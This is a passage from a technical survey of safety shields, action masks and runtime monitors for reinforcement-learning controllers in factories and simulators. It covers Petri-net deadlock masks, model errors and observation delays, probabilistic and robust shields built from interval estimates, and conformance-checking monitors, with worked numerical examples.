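A proof based on the clockwise model gives the same result for both controllers. Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore compute a controller's *tolerance*, the largest sets of extra transitions under which it still obeys its rule, and show how to design a controller with a required minimum tolerance. This requirement can conflict with maximal permissiveness, because a maximally permissive mask lets the plant come as close to a forbidden state as the model allows. In the factory, tolerating a failure of R2 means giving up the two markings that the permanent rule excludes.

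A later paper, *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023), applies the idea to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. In the model, a nurse chooses X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires. Standard verification shows that if the nurse keeps to this order, the machine never fires an X-ray beam without the flattener, a component that must be in place for that mode. The researchers then computed which departures from the order the machine could tolerate while remaining safe. It tolerated repeated presses of "enter" or the "up" key, but strictly fewer departures overall than another machine, the Therac-20. Comparing the two exposed the critical software bug, and with the bug fixed the two machines were equally tolerant.

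### An event that nobody recorded

Even a correct net gives wrong masks if its marking is wrong. Suppose R1 holds a line 1 job while R2 and R3 are empty, and a worker loads a line 2 job into R4 by hand, but nobody records it. The marking still has a token in "R4 idle" and one in the first control place, so the mask lets the line 1 job enter R3, which causes the deadlock that the control place was supposed to prevent.

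A worse error can follow once R3 has finished. The marking still shows R4 as idle, so the mask also lets the factory try to load a second job into the occupied machine.

Errors in the other direction usually stop work. If the program misses a job's departure from R4, it still records the machine as occupied and blocks the next job. Cancelled orders can have a similar effect. He and colleagues remove a cancelled job's token and release its machine. In a net with control places, the program must also return the control token. If it doesn't do this when a line 2 job is cancelled in R4, the first control place stays empty permanently. Line 1 can still use R2, but line 2 can never start another job.

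One remedy is to keep a list of every marking that is consistent with the reports so far. Carr and colleagues do this for environments that the controller can observe only partly. After each action, their program finds every state that could follow from those on the list and discards any that contradict the new observation. It permits an action only if, for every possible observation, the controller can still meet the specification from the new list. This is stricter than checking the states one by one, because each state may have a safe action even when no single action is safe in all of them.

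In the example, the list has two entries, "line 2 waiting" and "line 2 in R4". The mask blocks R3 but permits R2. He and colleagues give processing times of 20 units in R3 and 23 in R2, so if line 2 is in fact still waiting, the precaution adds three time units. If R2 is occupied, the job has to wait. A sensor check of R4 would shorten the list and might release the job. Similarly, in one of Carr and colleagues' tests, an agent had to escape from a faster robot that it could not always see. At one point the shield blocked two directions, and the agent scanned the whole grid instead.

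Carr and colleagues tested shields in six simulated grid worlds. One learning algorithm broke the rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with it. The shield needed only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. Without a shield, giving the agent the list of possible states sped up learning but did not make it safe.

### When the sensor is a neural network

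Some plants use cameras and neural networks to work out where things are, and these can mistake one state for another. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network return a set of possible states instead of its best guess. They use labelled test images to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set.

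The test case was a simulated robot that had to follow the centre line of a taxiway, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. Compared with a shield that used only the network's best guess, the new shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. But sometimes no single action was allowed in all the states in the set, and the robot got stuck. At the 95% setting this happened rarely enough that the robot completed more runs than with the simpler shield. At 99% and 99.5% the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

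A stuck controller needs a fallback, such as stopping or calling an operator. Scarbro and colleagues leave this choice to the designer. The 95% also depends on the test images resembling those the robot will see, and the shield can make them differ by changing where the robot goes.

A shield can also take into account how likely each state is. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate a range for each of the sensor's error rates and permit an action only if it is safe with a required probability throughout these ranges. In their worked example, the system is in state 1 with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is

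(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore passes if the required probability is 0.5, but not if it is 0.6. Carr and colleagues' approach would block it in both cases, because state 2 remains possible. Scarbro and Mangal consider that approach sound, but too cautious to use in some problems. Their method was too slow for the largest models they tested. A faster version that samples possible beliefs could handle those models, but it lacks the guarantee.

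### A marking that is correct but old

A marking can become outdated between the time the program reads it and the time the command takes effect. The agents described by He and colleagues take up to half a second to decide. If a line 2 job enters R4 in that time, sending a line 1 job into R3 causes the same deadlock as the missing record did. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that outdated measurements can lead to violations even when a controller normally performs acceptably.

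The program's own commands cause no such conflict if it updates the net as soon as it sends them. The danger comes from events the program did not start, such as manual loading.

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, include the delay in the game from which they compute the shield. When observations arrive up to δ steps late, the shield uses the last observed state and the δ actions chosen since then, and it permits a new action only if that action is safe whatever the environment has done in the meantime. The worst-case computing time grows exponentially with δ. To save time, the algorithm solves the game for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that cannot be kept safe with a short delay cannot be kept safe with a longer one, so the algorithm discards it before the next round.

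The original version replaces unsafe actions after the controller chooses them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also defines a version that acts before the controller chooses, as an action mask must.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in a driving simulator with half-second steps. A reckless driver approached a junction while another car came from the side. With longer delays, the shield made the driver's car brake earlier. It prevented a collision in every test. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. In a second test with pedestrians, the car occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe action left, because the model rounded positions and speeds. The car never broke the safety rule in that test, but the guarantee didn't cover those states.

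They measured the effect of the delay in a grid world where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, with the version of the shield that chose replacement actions by their distance from danger.

| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

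With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures, although the shield replaced only about 6% of its actions. More than half of the loss came with the first step of delay. The researchers attribute the loss to the shield having to keep the robot farther from the child. The robot may also have planned less well because it, too, received its information late.

Messages can also get lost. In *Online State Estimation for Supervisor Synthesis in Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays*, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2022) design supervisors for plants in which both event reports and commands may arrive late or not at all. They assume that messages arrive in the order they were sent, and that the delay and the number of losses in a row are limited. Their program tracks every state the plant may be in, along with the messages that may still be in transit.

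They measure delay in events, not seconds. A slow network is harmless while nothing happens, but a burst of events within a second can exceed the limit. In the four-resource factory, a delay of one event is too long for the original mask. If line 2 enters R4 and line 1 enters R3 before the report of line 2's move arrives, the factory deadlocks.

Assuming the worst about every late message would block many safe actions. Hou and colleagues block fewer by taking the supervisor's past commands into account. If a command forbidding line 2 from entering R4 has been in force throughout, the job must still be waiting, even if reports are missing, so line 1 may use R3. They note that earlier methods often treated states as possible when the supervisor had already ruled them out.

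### A hazard that nobody wrote down

The guarantee covers only the states that someone has forbidden. Suppose R2 and R3 share an extraction fan that can remove the fumes from only one of them at a time. The rule should be

(jobs in R2) + (jobs in R3) ≤ 1

but nobody has written it down. The net predicts every movement correctly and the marking is up to date, so the mask permits jobs in both machines, and the workshop fills with fumes. By the terms of the guarantee, nothing has gone wrong.

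Once someone notices the hazard, a control place can enforce the rule, but the rule creates a new deadlock. When a line 1 job is in R1 and a line 2 job is in R3, the rule bars the line 1 job from entering R2 because R3 is in use. The factory is then stuck, as it was when R2 was broken. The designer therefore has to repeat the backward search after adding any rule.

The Therac-25 study has a similar gap. Requiring the flattener to be in place for X-rays protects patients from an overdose. Meira-Góes and colleagues mention a stricter rule that also requires another component, the spreader, to be in place in electron mode, because a flattener left there could cause an underdose. A machine can satisfy the first rule and break the second. Even with a larger model, someone who knows the plant still has to list its hazards, including those that involve people or equipment missing from the net.

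### Why the failure is sudden and training hides it

If even one token in a Petri net's marking is wrong, a move that the model treats as safe can cause a deadlock, however accurate the rest of the marking is. A small error in a model of a tank, by contrast, often causes only a small overflow.

A trained controller may also be more likely than a random one to take an action that the model wrongly allows. In the example with the unrecorded job, R3 is three time units faster than R2, so training a controller to shorten the makespan can lead it to choose R3. The share of wrongly allowed actions in the model is therefore a poor predictor of how often the controller will take one.

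The controller also may not have learnt to avoid the actions that the mask normally blocks. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield, then switched it off abruptly while training continued. The agents broke the rules in an average of 1,867 of 5,000 episodes. When the researchers instead applied the shield with a gradually falling probability, the average was 27. A model error is less drastic than switching off the shield, because it disables the mask only in some states.

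Training cannot correct an error in the net if the simulator and the mask both come from that net. He et al. use one Petri net for both. Lassoued et al. also train on their net, and they value this because the controller needs less interaction with the real system. If the net lacks an event, that event never occurs in training, so even a million episodes without a violation provide no evidence about it. The controller also receives full reward for actions that would be dangerous in the real plant.

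*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the shield's model from the training environment with a single command. The user does not have to read this model. The shield's model therefore matches the simulator, but it also repeats any differences between the simulator and the real plant. To find such errors before the plant runs, engineers need a second simulator, not derived from the net, with breakdowns, lost messages and delays that the mask was not designed for.

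## How much safety is left when the model's probabilities are uncertain?

A mask that allows no risk needs no probabilities, but it would halt a plant where every useful action carries some small risk. Such a plant needs a *probabilistic shield*, which keeps the chance of a violation below a chosen threshold. The shield's guarantee is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Over a long run, errors in those probabilities that are too small to notice in a single step can add up to far more risk than the threshold allows.

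### Why a plant may have to accept some risk

The backward search does not account for how rare an event is, so a zero-risk mask keeps an AGV parked even if its brakes fail only once in a million trips. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that zero-risk shields may block most actions for this reason.

A probabilistic shield replaces the yes/no search with a calculation of risk. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that any controller can achieve from state s. It is 1 in a forbidden state, and elsewhere

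V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The simplest shield permits an action if this sum is at most a threshold θ. It assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible afterwards.

This shield does not account for risks the controller has already taken. With θ at 5%, it lets an AGV take a shortcut with a 1% chance of collision on every trip, even though these risks add up over many trips. Risks add up in the same way over the steps of a chemical batch.

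Many shields also look only a limited number of steps ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long, where the more rewarding one was dangerous. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, the trained controller had an accident in 40.1% of runs, as often as without a shield. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the controller had none.

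### Safe controllers that a shield cannot all permit

When no risk is allowed, a designer can aim for a maximally permissive mask. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1. A small version of their example shows why. A reactor receives a batch of type A or type B with equal probability. The fast recipe ruins 2% of batches of either type, the slow recipe ruins none, and the overall risk of ruining a batch may be at most 1%.

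A controller that uses the fast recipe for only one batch type, A or B, is safe, but one that uses it for both has a risk of 2%. When a type A batch arrives and the controller proposes the fast recipe, the shield cannot determine whether this is safe, because that depends on what the controller would have done with a type B batch.

The shield must therefore be based on an assumption about the situations that did not arise. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, based on the safest possible behaviour in those situations, and a pessimistic one, based on the worst. In their tests, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a zero-risk shield. The optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it does not guarantee that the threshold is met.

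A designer can also decide this in advance, for example by reserving the fast recipe for type A. Heck and colleagues automate this with a program that starts from a zero-risk shield and goes through records of past decisions. It permits a recorded decision if the riskiest controller the shield would then allow stays within the threshold. The result depends on the order of the records, so if a type A batch comes first, type A gets the fast recipe and type B never does. The program updates the shield only between runs, because changing it during a run can let unsafe controllers through.

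### How small errors add up

All of these shields need the transition probabilities. We can measure error in them with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that in every state and for every action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the plant's.

We can then imagine running the model and the plant side by side with the same controller, and coupling their random outcomes so that they agree as often as possible. As long as both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, and in that case either both break the rule or neither does. Their violation probabilities therefore differ by at most

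1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves this bound for a general class of Markov chains and shows that it is tight. The table gives the possible increase in the violation probability, in percentage points.

| Error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
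| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose a shield certifies a risk of 0.1% over 1,000 steps. If the model is off by 0.0001 per step, the true risk could be as high as 9.6%, nearly a hundred times the certified figure. A plant reaches 9.6% if every step carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous jam that the model omits. Even keeping the true risk below 0.2% requires an error of no more than about one in a million per step.

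The bound covers the worst case, and many errors have a smaller effect. If the model is wrong only about whether a job takes 17 or 18 minutes, and both times are safe, the violation probability may not change. Engineers therefore need to be most accurate about the probabilities of the few transitions that lead towards forbidden states.

### How many trials a small probability needs

Suppose an engineer tries an action n times without a failure. If the true failure probability were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out every value above 0.0001 with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% at p = 0.0001:

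n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. At one trial a minute, 30,000 trials take three weeks of continuous operation. The 1,000-step example needs a bound of one in a million, which takes three million failure-free trials, or 5.7 years at the same rate.

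A plant has many such probabilities, and the engineer usually wants 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. With 1,000 bounds, each can have only a 0.00005 chance of being wrong, so each needs about 99,000 trials instead of 30,000. Engineers can avoid most of these trials where they have good reason to think a probability is the same in many states. For example, if a gripper drops parts equally often at every machine, they can pool the data from all the machines.

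### Preparing for the worst plausible plant

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds the uncertainty into the shield. The method samples each action in each state and computes a range for every transition probability. These ranges define a *robust MDP*, which has a set of possible distributions for each action in each state, while an ordinary MDP has only one. The shield must keep the risk below the threshold for every distribution in the set, as if an adversary picked the worst one at each step.

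The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from a count. Suppose a robot has spilled solvent in 20 of 1,000 fast pours and in none of 1,000 slow ones. The 95% intervals for the probability of a spill are then about 1.2% to 3.1% for a fast pour and 0 to 0.4% for a slow one.

The next step is to compute the lowest risk that a controller can guarantee from each state. This again works backwards from the forbidden states, where β(s) is 1. Elsewhere,

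β(s) = min over a of ( max over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s′) β(s′) )

where 𝒫(s,a) is the set of distributions that fit the intervals. This calculation is called the robust Bellman operator. If the robot has one pour left, β is 0.4%, because it can pour slowly. If it has two left, β is 0.8%.

The shield then gives the controller a *violation budget*, which starts at the accepted risk p. At each step the controller chooses an action, or probabilities for several actions, and assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. No budget may be lower than β(s′), and the worst-case average must not exceed the current budget y:

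max over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s′) v(s′) ≤ y

If the controller randomises, the left side is averaged over its choices. Suppose p is 5% and two pours remain. If the robot pours fast first, the chance of a spill is up to 3.1%, which leaves a budget of (5 − 3.1)/0.969 = 2.0% for the second pour. A second fast pour would need 3.1%, so the robot may pour fast again with a probability of at most 58% and must otherwise pour slowly. If it pours slowly first, 4.6% remains and it may make the second pour at either speed.

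A shield based on point estimates would use risks of 2% and zero, calculate a 4.0% risk for two fast pours, and permit them. If a fast pour spills 3.1% of the time, the true risk of two is 6.1%.

The budget also solves the problem of the two batch types. The controller has to divide its 1% between them before the type is known, for example by assigning 2% to type A and nothing to type B. Heck and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply because it concerns shields that are not given such a division in advance.

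### What the theorems guarantee

The paper proves that the shield is *sound*, meaning that whatever the controller does within the budget rule, the risk stays at or below p for every distribution in the robust MDP. A forbidden state always has a budget of 1, and the expected budget never rises above its starting value p, so the probability of reaching a forbidden state cannot exceed p. The shield also always leaves the controller at least one permitted choice. These results require a model with finitely many safety-relevant states and a starting state where β is at most p.

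If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the same guarantee holds for the real plant. The user can choose how likely the intervals are to contain all the true probabilities. For 95%, the program divides the remaining 5% chance of error among the intervals.

The paper also proves that the shield is nearly optimal, meaning that it reduces the controller's reward only slightly compared with the best safe policy. This proof further assumes that the starting value of β is strictly below p and that, if the shield uses simplified states, each sequence of simplified states and actions corresponds to only one real sequence. Under these assumptions, a shield with an exact β causes no loss of reward on the robust MDP.

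On the real plant there is some loss, because the shield also prepares for distributions that are not the true one. The bound on this loss contains the term

(Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ)

where η is the largest distance between the true distribution and any in the learned set, and Δ is the resulting error in the lowest achievable risk. κ measures by how much the safest policy beats the threshold, and T is a number of steps chosen to make the whole bound as small as possible. The per-step error again accumulates over T steps, but here it costs reward, not safety.

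The bound shrinks to zero as the data grow, but it can be very loose before then. With an η of 0.0001, a κ of one percentage point and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound allows the controller to lose about 41% of the range of possible returns, even when Δ is zero.

### How the robust shields performed

The researchers tested the shields in two versions of each of three simulated environments: a media player managing its buffer, a robot crossing a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. They took from 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state and set the overall confidence to 95%. The shield for Pacman needed only 4,624 states because it left out the coins, which do not affect safety.

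The study compared two robust shields with one that was given the exact probabilities and one that used point estimates of them. One robust shield was given the possible transitions, while the other inferred them from the samples.

Both robust shields kept the measured risk within the threshold wherever the program could build them. The shield with point estimates often exceeded the threshold with small and medium samples but still earned high rewards, for instance in Pacman, so judging the controllers by reward alone could have favored the unsafe one. The robust shields earned less with small samples, but their rewards came close to those of the shield with exact probabilities as the samples grew. In the version of Pacman where moves sometimes went wrong, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold.

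The accepted risks were much higher than a factory would tolerate. Four of the six tests allowed a violation in half of all episodes, one in 5% and one in 1%. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of 6.4%, so the assurance for the 5% and 1% thresholds comes from the proof, not the test results.

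The samples would also have been too small to certify a low risk over a long run. If 10,000 intervals share the 5% chance of error, a failure that never occurred in 20,000 samples could still have a probability of 0.00065 per step, which gives a 48% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 steps.

### Other shields that use intervals

Other papers combine intervals with simpler rules. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen's *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a threshold in each state and ignores past risk, as in the AGV example with the shortcut. Reed and Lahijanian's *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) removes actions one after another until every remaining policy is safe, if possible. The table shows what each shield does with the two solvent pours at an accepted risk of 5%.

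| Shield | First pour | Second pour | Highest permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in each state (Galesloot and colleagues) | fast or slow | fast or slow | 6.1% |
| Removing actions (Reed and Lahijanian) | slow | fast or slow | 3.5% |
| Violation budget (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) | fast or slow | fast or slow; after a fast first pour, fast at most 58% of the time | 5.0% |

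Checking each state against the threshold separately permits too much because it does not add the two risks together. Removing actions is safe, but it prevents the robot from ever pouring fast first, even if it would pour slowly afterwards.

Galesloot and colleagues compute their shield from a fixed set of past data, so the controller does not have to try anything new in the plant. They ran each of four simulated tests 1,000 times. With little data, the shielded methods produced better and safer controllers than the same methods without a shield. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded controllers did better on average than the average unshielded controller.

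Their intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) around the estimate from n samples, where δ is the accepted chance of error. This method is simple but needs far more samples than necessary when failures are rare. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.0001 requires 184 million samples, whereas the upper limit of a Clopper–Pearson interval falls to 0.0001 after about 37,000 samples without a failure. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods can give narrower intervals.

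Reed and Lahijanian use data to build their model of continuous quantities, and its probability intervals also cover the rounding error from dividing the states into cells. They tested the shield on a simulated Earth-observing satellite that must not run out of power or overspeed its reaction wheels. Building the 51,450-state model took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes. With actions chosen at random, all 1,000 unshielded satellites failed well before the end of ten orbits, and all 1,000 shielded ones survived.

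But the guarantee covered only the next two steps, each lasting up to a minute. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the program found no safe action in any state. They attribute this to the simplified description of the satellite, which includes the speed of the wheels but not the direction they spin.

### Learning the probabilities on the job

Brorholt and colleagues update the intervals while the controller trains. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action. The controller then never tries it, so the interval never narrows, even if the true risk is 10%. To avoid this, their controller chooses at random among all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but in a plant the shield would give no protection during these steps.

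The robust shield was not always the safest. In a test where an aircraft had to avoid another one, controllers trained with the standard robust shield failed in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% limit. Early in training, the controller found a mediocre route and gathered a lot of data about it. The shield then rated that route as safer than less explored ones, whose intervals were still wide, and kept the controller on it. Most of the time no action met the limit, so the shield permitted whichever actions looked least dangerous. Updating the shield more often raised the failure rate, which was 12.9% with an update every 250 training episodes and 7.0% with one every 2,000.

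### Shields that simulate the future

For a plant with camera images or many continuous quantities, it may not even be possible to list the states. *Approximate model-based shielding* trains a neural network to predict what the plant will do next. Before each action, the method uses this network to simulate many possible futures. If too many contain a safety violation, a backup controller takes over.

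Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, prove how accurate such a shield can be. To estimate the risk over the next n steps to within e, with a chance of error of at most δ, it needs

m ≥ (2/e²) ln(2/δ)

simulated futures. For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is about 74,000 futures for each decision. For ten percentage points it is 738.

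The theorem also requires the network's predictions to be close to the truth in every state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true distributions, another measure of how much they differ, may be at most e²/(2n²). This keeps the total variation distance at or below e/(2n) per step, so the model's error adds up to at most e/2 over n steps, leaving the other e/2 for sampling error. With e at 0.01 and n at 20, the total variation distance may be at most 0.00025 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition quite strong and say that it may hold only after the controller has explored the whole state space well enough.

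In three simulated tasks where a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards, the best version of the shield reduced violations during training by 43% to 63% compared with a method that only penalised them. The shielded controllers still committed between 9,354 and 29,720 violations per task and earned less reward. Such a shield can reduce damage during training, but it could not replace a mask that prevents two jobs from occupying the same machine at once.

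### What 95% confidence leaves out

The accepted risk p is a limit on the plant's probability of failure, and the 95% is the confidence that the limit holds, given the data. With a p of 0.1%, there can still be a 5% chance that the samples were misleading and the true probability is higher. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many trials. To bound a failure probability by 0.0001, for example, takes 30,000 trials without a failure at 95% confidence and 69,000 at 99.9%.

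The confidence applies only to the system that supplied the samples. In the tests of the robust shield, that system was a simulator, where the program could try every action in every state thousands of times. Nobody can do this with the dangerous actions in a real plant. The formula also requires independent samples. If spills cluster because one bad seal causes ten of them, 1,000 pours provide less information than 1,000 independent samples would.

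Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. assume that the list of possible transitions is correct. If an event is missing from the list, as with the unmodelled breakdowns in the previous section, collecting more data does not widen any interval to include it. The robust shield can work without the list, but only with an assumed minimum probability for every transition that exists. With a minimum of 1%, 367 samples with the same outcome are enough to rule out any other outcome at 95% confidence. With a minimum of 0.01%, it takes about 37,000. The guarantee does not cover failures rarer than the assumed minimum. A missing event with a probability of 0.005% per step still has a 4.9% chance of occurring over 1,000 steps.

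Uncertain sensors raise the same issue. Scarbro and Mangal estimate ranges for a sensor's error rates but assume that the plant's dynamics are known, so a shield that accounts for camera errors can still rely on a wrong model of the machine.

Finally, all these methods assume that the probabilities stay the same, but machines wear, suppliers change and operators find new ways of working. In the Weibull model of breakdowns with β = 2, for example, a bound that was correct at the end of a machine's first year can be too low by a factor of two a year later. The interval computed from the old samples is still just as narrow, so its width doesn't show that the plant has changed.

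## How can model errors be caught while the plant is running?

A program that computes a mask can also check the model behind it, because it already updates the marking after every event. When a sensor reports an event, the program looks up the matching transition t and raises an alarm if

M(p) < Pre(p,t) for some place p

which means that the event was not enabled. Suppose the machine with four places finishes a part, the report of "finish" gets lost, and a worker starts the next part by hand. In the net, "machine idle" is still empty, so the second "start" raises an alarm. The check needs only a few comparisons and no probabilities.

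### Errors that raise no alarm

This monitor misses any error that leaves every reported event enabled. When a worker in the four-resource factory loads R4 without recording it, the net still enables the next job's moves into R3 and R4, so the error goes unnoticed until one job hits another. A sensor that detects whether R4 is occupied would expose the error before either move. The program should therefore check sensor readings against token counts, as well as events against transitions.

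A missing event raises no alarm either. If R2 breaks down and nobody reports it, the expected "finish" never arrives, but no forbidden event occurs. The program could use deadlines to catch this. For example, a job in R3 takes 20 time units, so the program could raise an alarm after 25 units without a "finish". Deadlines also reveal deadlocks, but only after they have happened.

Engineers can model events that have no sensor by adding unobservable transitions to the net, as *Distributed Diagnosability Analysis with Petri Nets* (2015) does for faults. The program then works out which firing sequences could have produced the reports. As *An example illustrating the imprecision of the efficient approach* (2012) explains, a fault certainly occurred if all of these sequences contain it, and possibly occurred if only some do. The program cannot identify a fault that engineers left out of the net,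 because none of the sequences will contain it.

### Replaying the log

In process mining, the analysis of event logs from organisations and factories, comparing a log with a model is called conformance checking. One common method, token-based replay, fires the logged events in the net one by one. When an event is not enabled, the program inserts the missing tokens and continues, as *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) interprets missing tokens and tokens left over at the end as local violations.

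If the machine processes two parts and the first "finish" gets lost, the log reads "start, start, finish". Counting the initial marking as produced and the expected final marking as consumed, the replay produces 7 tokens, consumes 8, inserts 2 and leaves 1 over. The usual fitness score is

½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced) = ½(1 − 2/8) + ½(1 − 1/7) ≈ 0.80

An auditor can use this score to compare departments, but it makes a poor alarm because one error barely lowers it when the plant handles many parts. With a thousand parts and the same lost report, the score is still 0.9996, so a plant monitor should react to the first missing token instead.

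The mask should not use the repaired marking either. After the replay above, "machine idle" and "machine working" hold one token each, although they should hold only one between them. If a faulty sensor now reports another "finish", the net accepts it and "machine idle" has two tokens, so the mask could permit two starts in a row. After an alarm, someone therefore has to determine the marking from the plant itself.

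*Alignments* can narrow the search. An alignment matches the log to the most similar sequence that the net can produce, and *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls this the state of the art in conformance checking. If the log shows "start, start", an unreported "finish" and a false second "start" are equally close explanations. They imply different numbers of finished parts, so a worker can find out which is right by counting the parts.

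*Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) updates such alignments as each event arrives. *I Will Survive* (2022) argues that the computation they require limits their use in practice. This matters less in a workshop with a few events a minute than in a company that handles thousands of orders at once.

### Monitoring levels and temperatures

For continuous quantities, the monitor has to compare measurements with equations. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such monitors from a proof that the modelled plant is safe. Fulton and Platzer (2019) describe its two parts in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. A *controller monitor* checks before each action that the proof covers it. A *model monitor* checks afterwards that the plant's change of state is consistent with the model.

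For the hot water tank, the controller monitor permits opening the valve at up to 94 litres, if the last change was at least three seconds ago. While the valve is open, the model monitor checks that the level L changes over t seconds by

0 ≤ L(t) − L(0) ≤ 2t

because the net flow is between 0 and 2 litres per second. Older safety monitors, known as Simplex monitors, only check the controls. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that ModelPlex monitors also check compliance with the whole model, and that the monitors themselves come with a proof.

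Suppose the inflow can really reach 2.5 litres per second. If it first does so when the tank holds 50 litres, the alarm comes early enough to prevent an overflow. But if it does so just after the valve opens at 94 litres, the alarm comes one second later, at 96.5 litres, and the three-second rule keeps the valve open for another two seconds, long enough for the tank to overflow. The emergency response must therefore be allowed to break this rule, which only protects the valve from wear.

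Sensor errors delay the alarm further. If each reading can be wrong by half a litre, the monitor has to tolerate a measured rise of up to 2t + 1 litres in t seconds. A true rise of 2.5 litres in one second can then pass unnoticed, and an alarm is certain only after more than four seconds at the highest flow. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to plants whose sensors show only part of the state, but no proof can recover the information that the sensors miss.

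### Acting safely under several models

A failed monitor check shows that the model is wrong but not which model is right. In earlier work, Fulton and Platzer let the learner try actions outside the set proven safe once the model had failed, without a safety guarantee. Their 2019 method instead starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors, and the controller may take only actions that are safe in all of them. After each step, the program discards the candidates that are inconsistent with what happened.

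If the true model is among the candidates, the plant stays safe throughout. The true model is always consistent with the observations, so the program never discards it and permits only actions that are safe in it. Discarding a candidate can only widen the controller's choice of actions. An active version of the method gives priority to safe actions whose results will distinguish between the remaining candidates.

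Fulton and Platzer tested this method on a simulated car that had to keep its distance from the car ahead, while an unknown factor changed the effect of its acceleration. The car had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 under their earlier method. The factor stayed constant within each episode, which made incorrect candidate models easy to identify.

The tank is a harder case. Suppose the candidate models cap the inflow at 2, 2.5 and 3 litres per second. The controller must start with the strictest limit for opening the valve, 91 litres, which comes from the 3-litre cap. A net rise of 2.3 litres in one second rules out the 2-litre cap, but no behaviour of the tank can rule out the 3-litre cap, because it allows everything the others allow. The limit therefore stays at 91 litres unless an engineer has other evidence, such as a measurement of the pipe's capacity. *Adaptive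 Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes room for such evidence by proving safety for any value of an unknown quantity and inserting tighter bounds as they become available, but it does not guarantee when they will.

Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining candidate model, so it permits every action once no candidates remain. This can happen if the true inflow can reach 3.5, because the plant's behavior may eventually contradict all three candidates. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, but a program for a real plant has to test for it and switch to a fallback.

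### Shields that change with the plant

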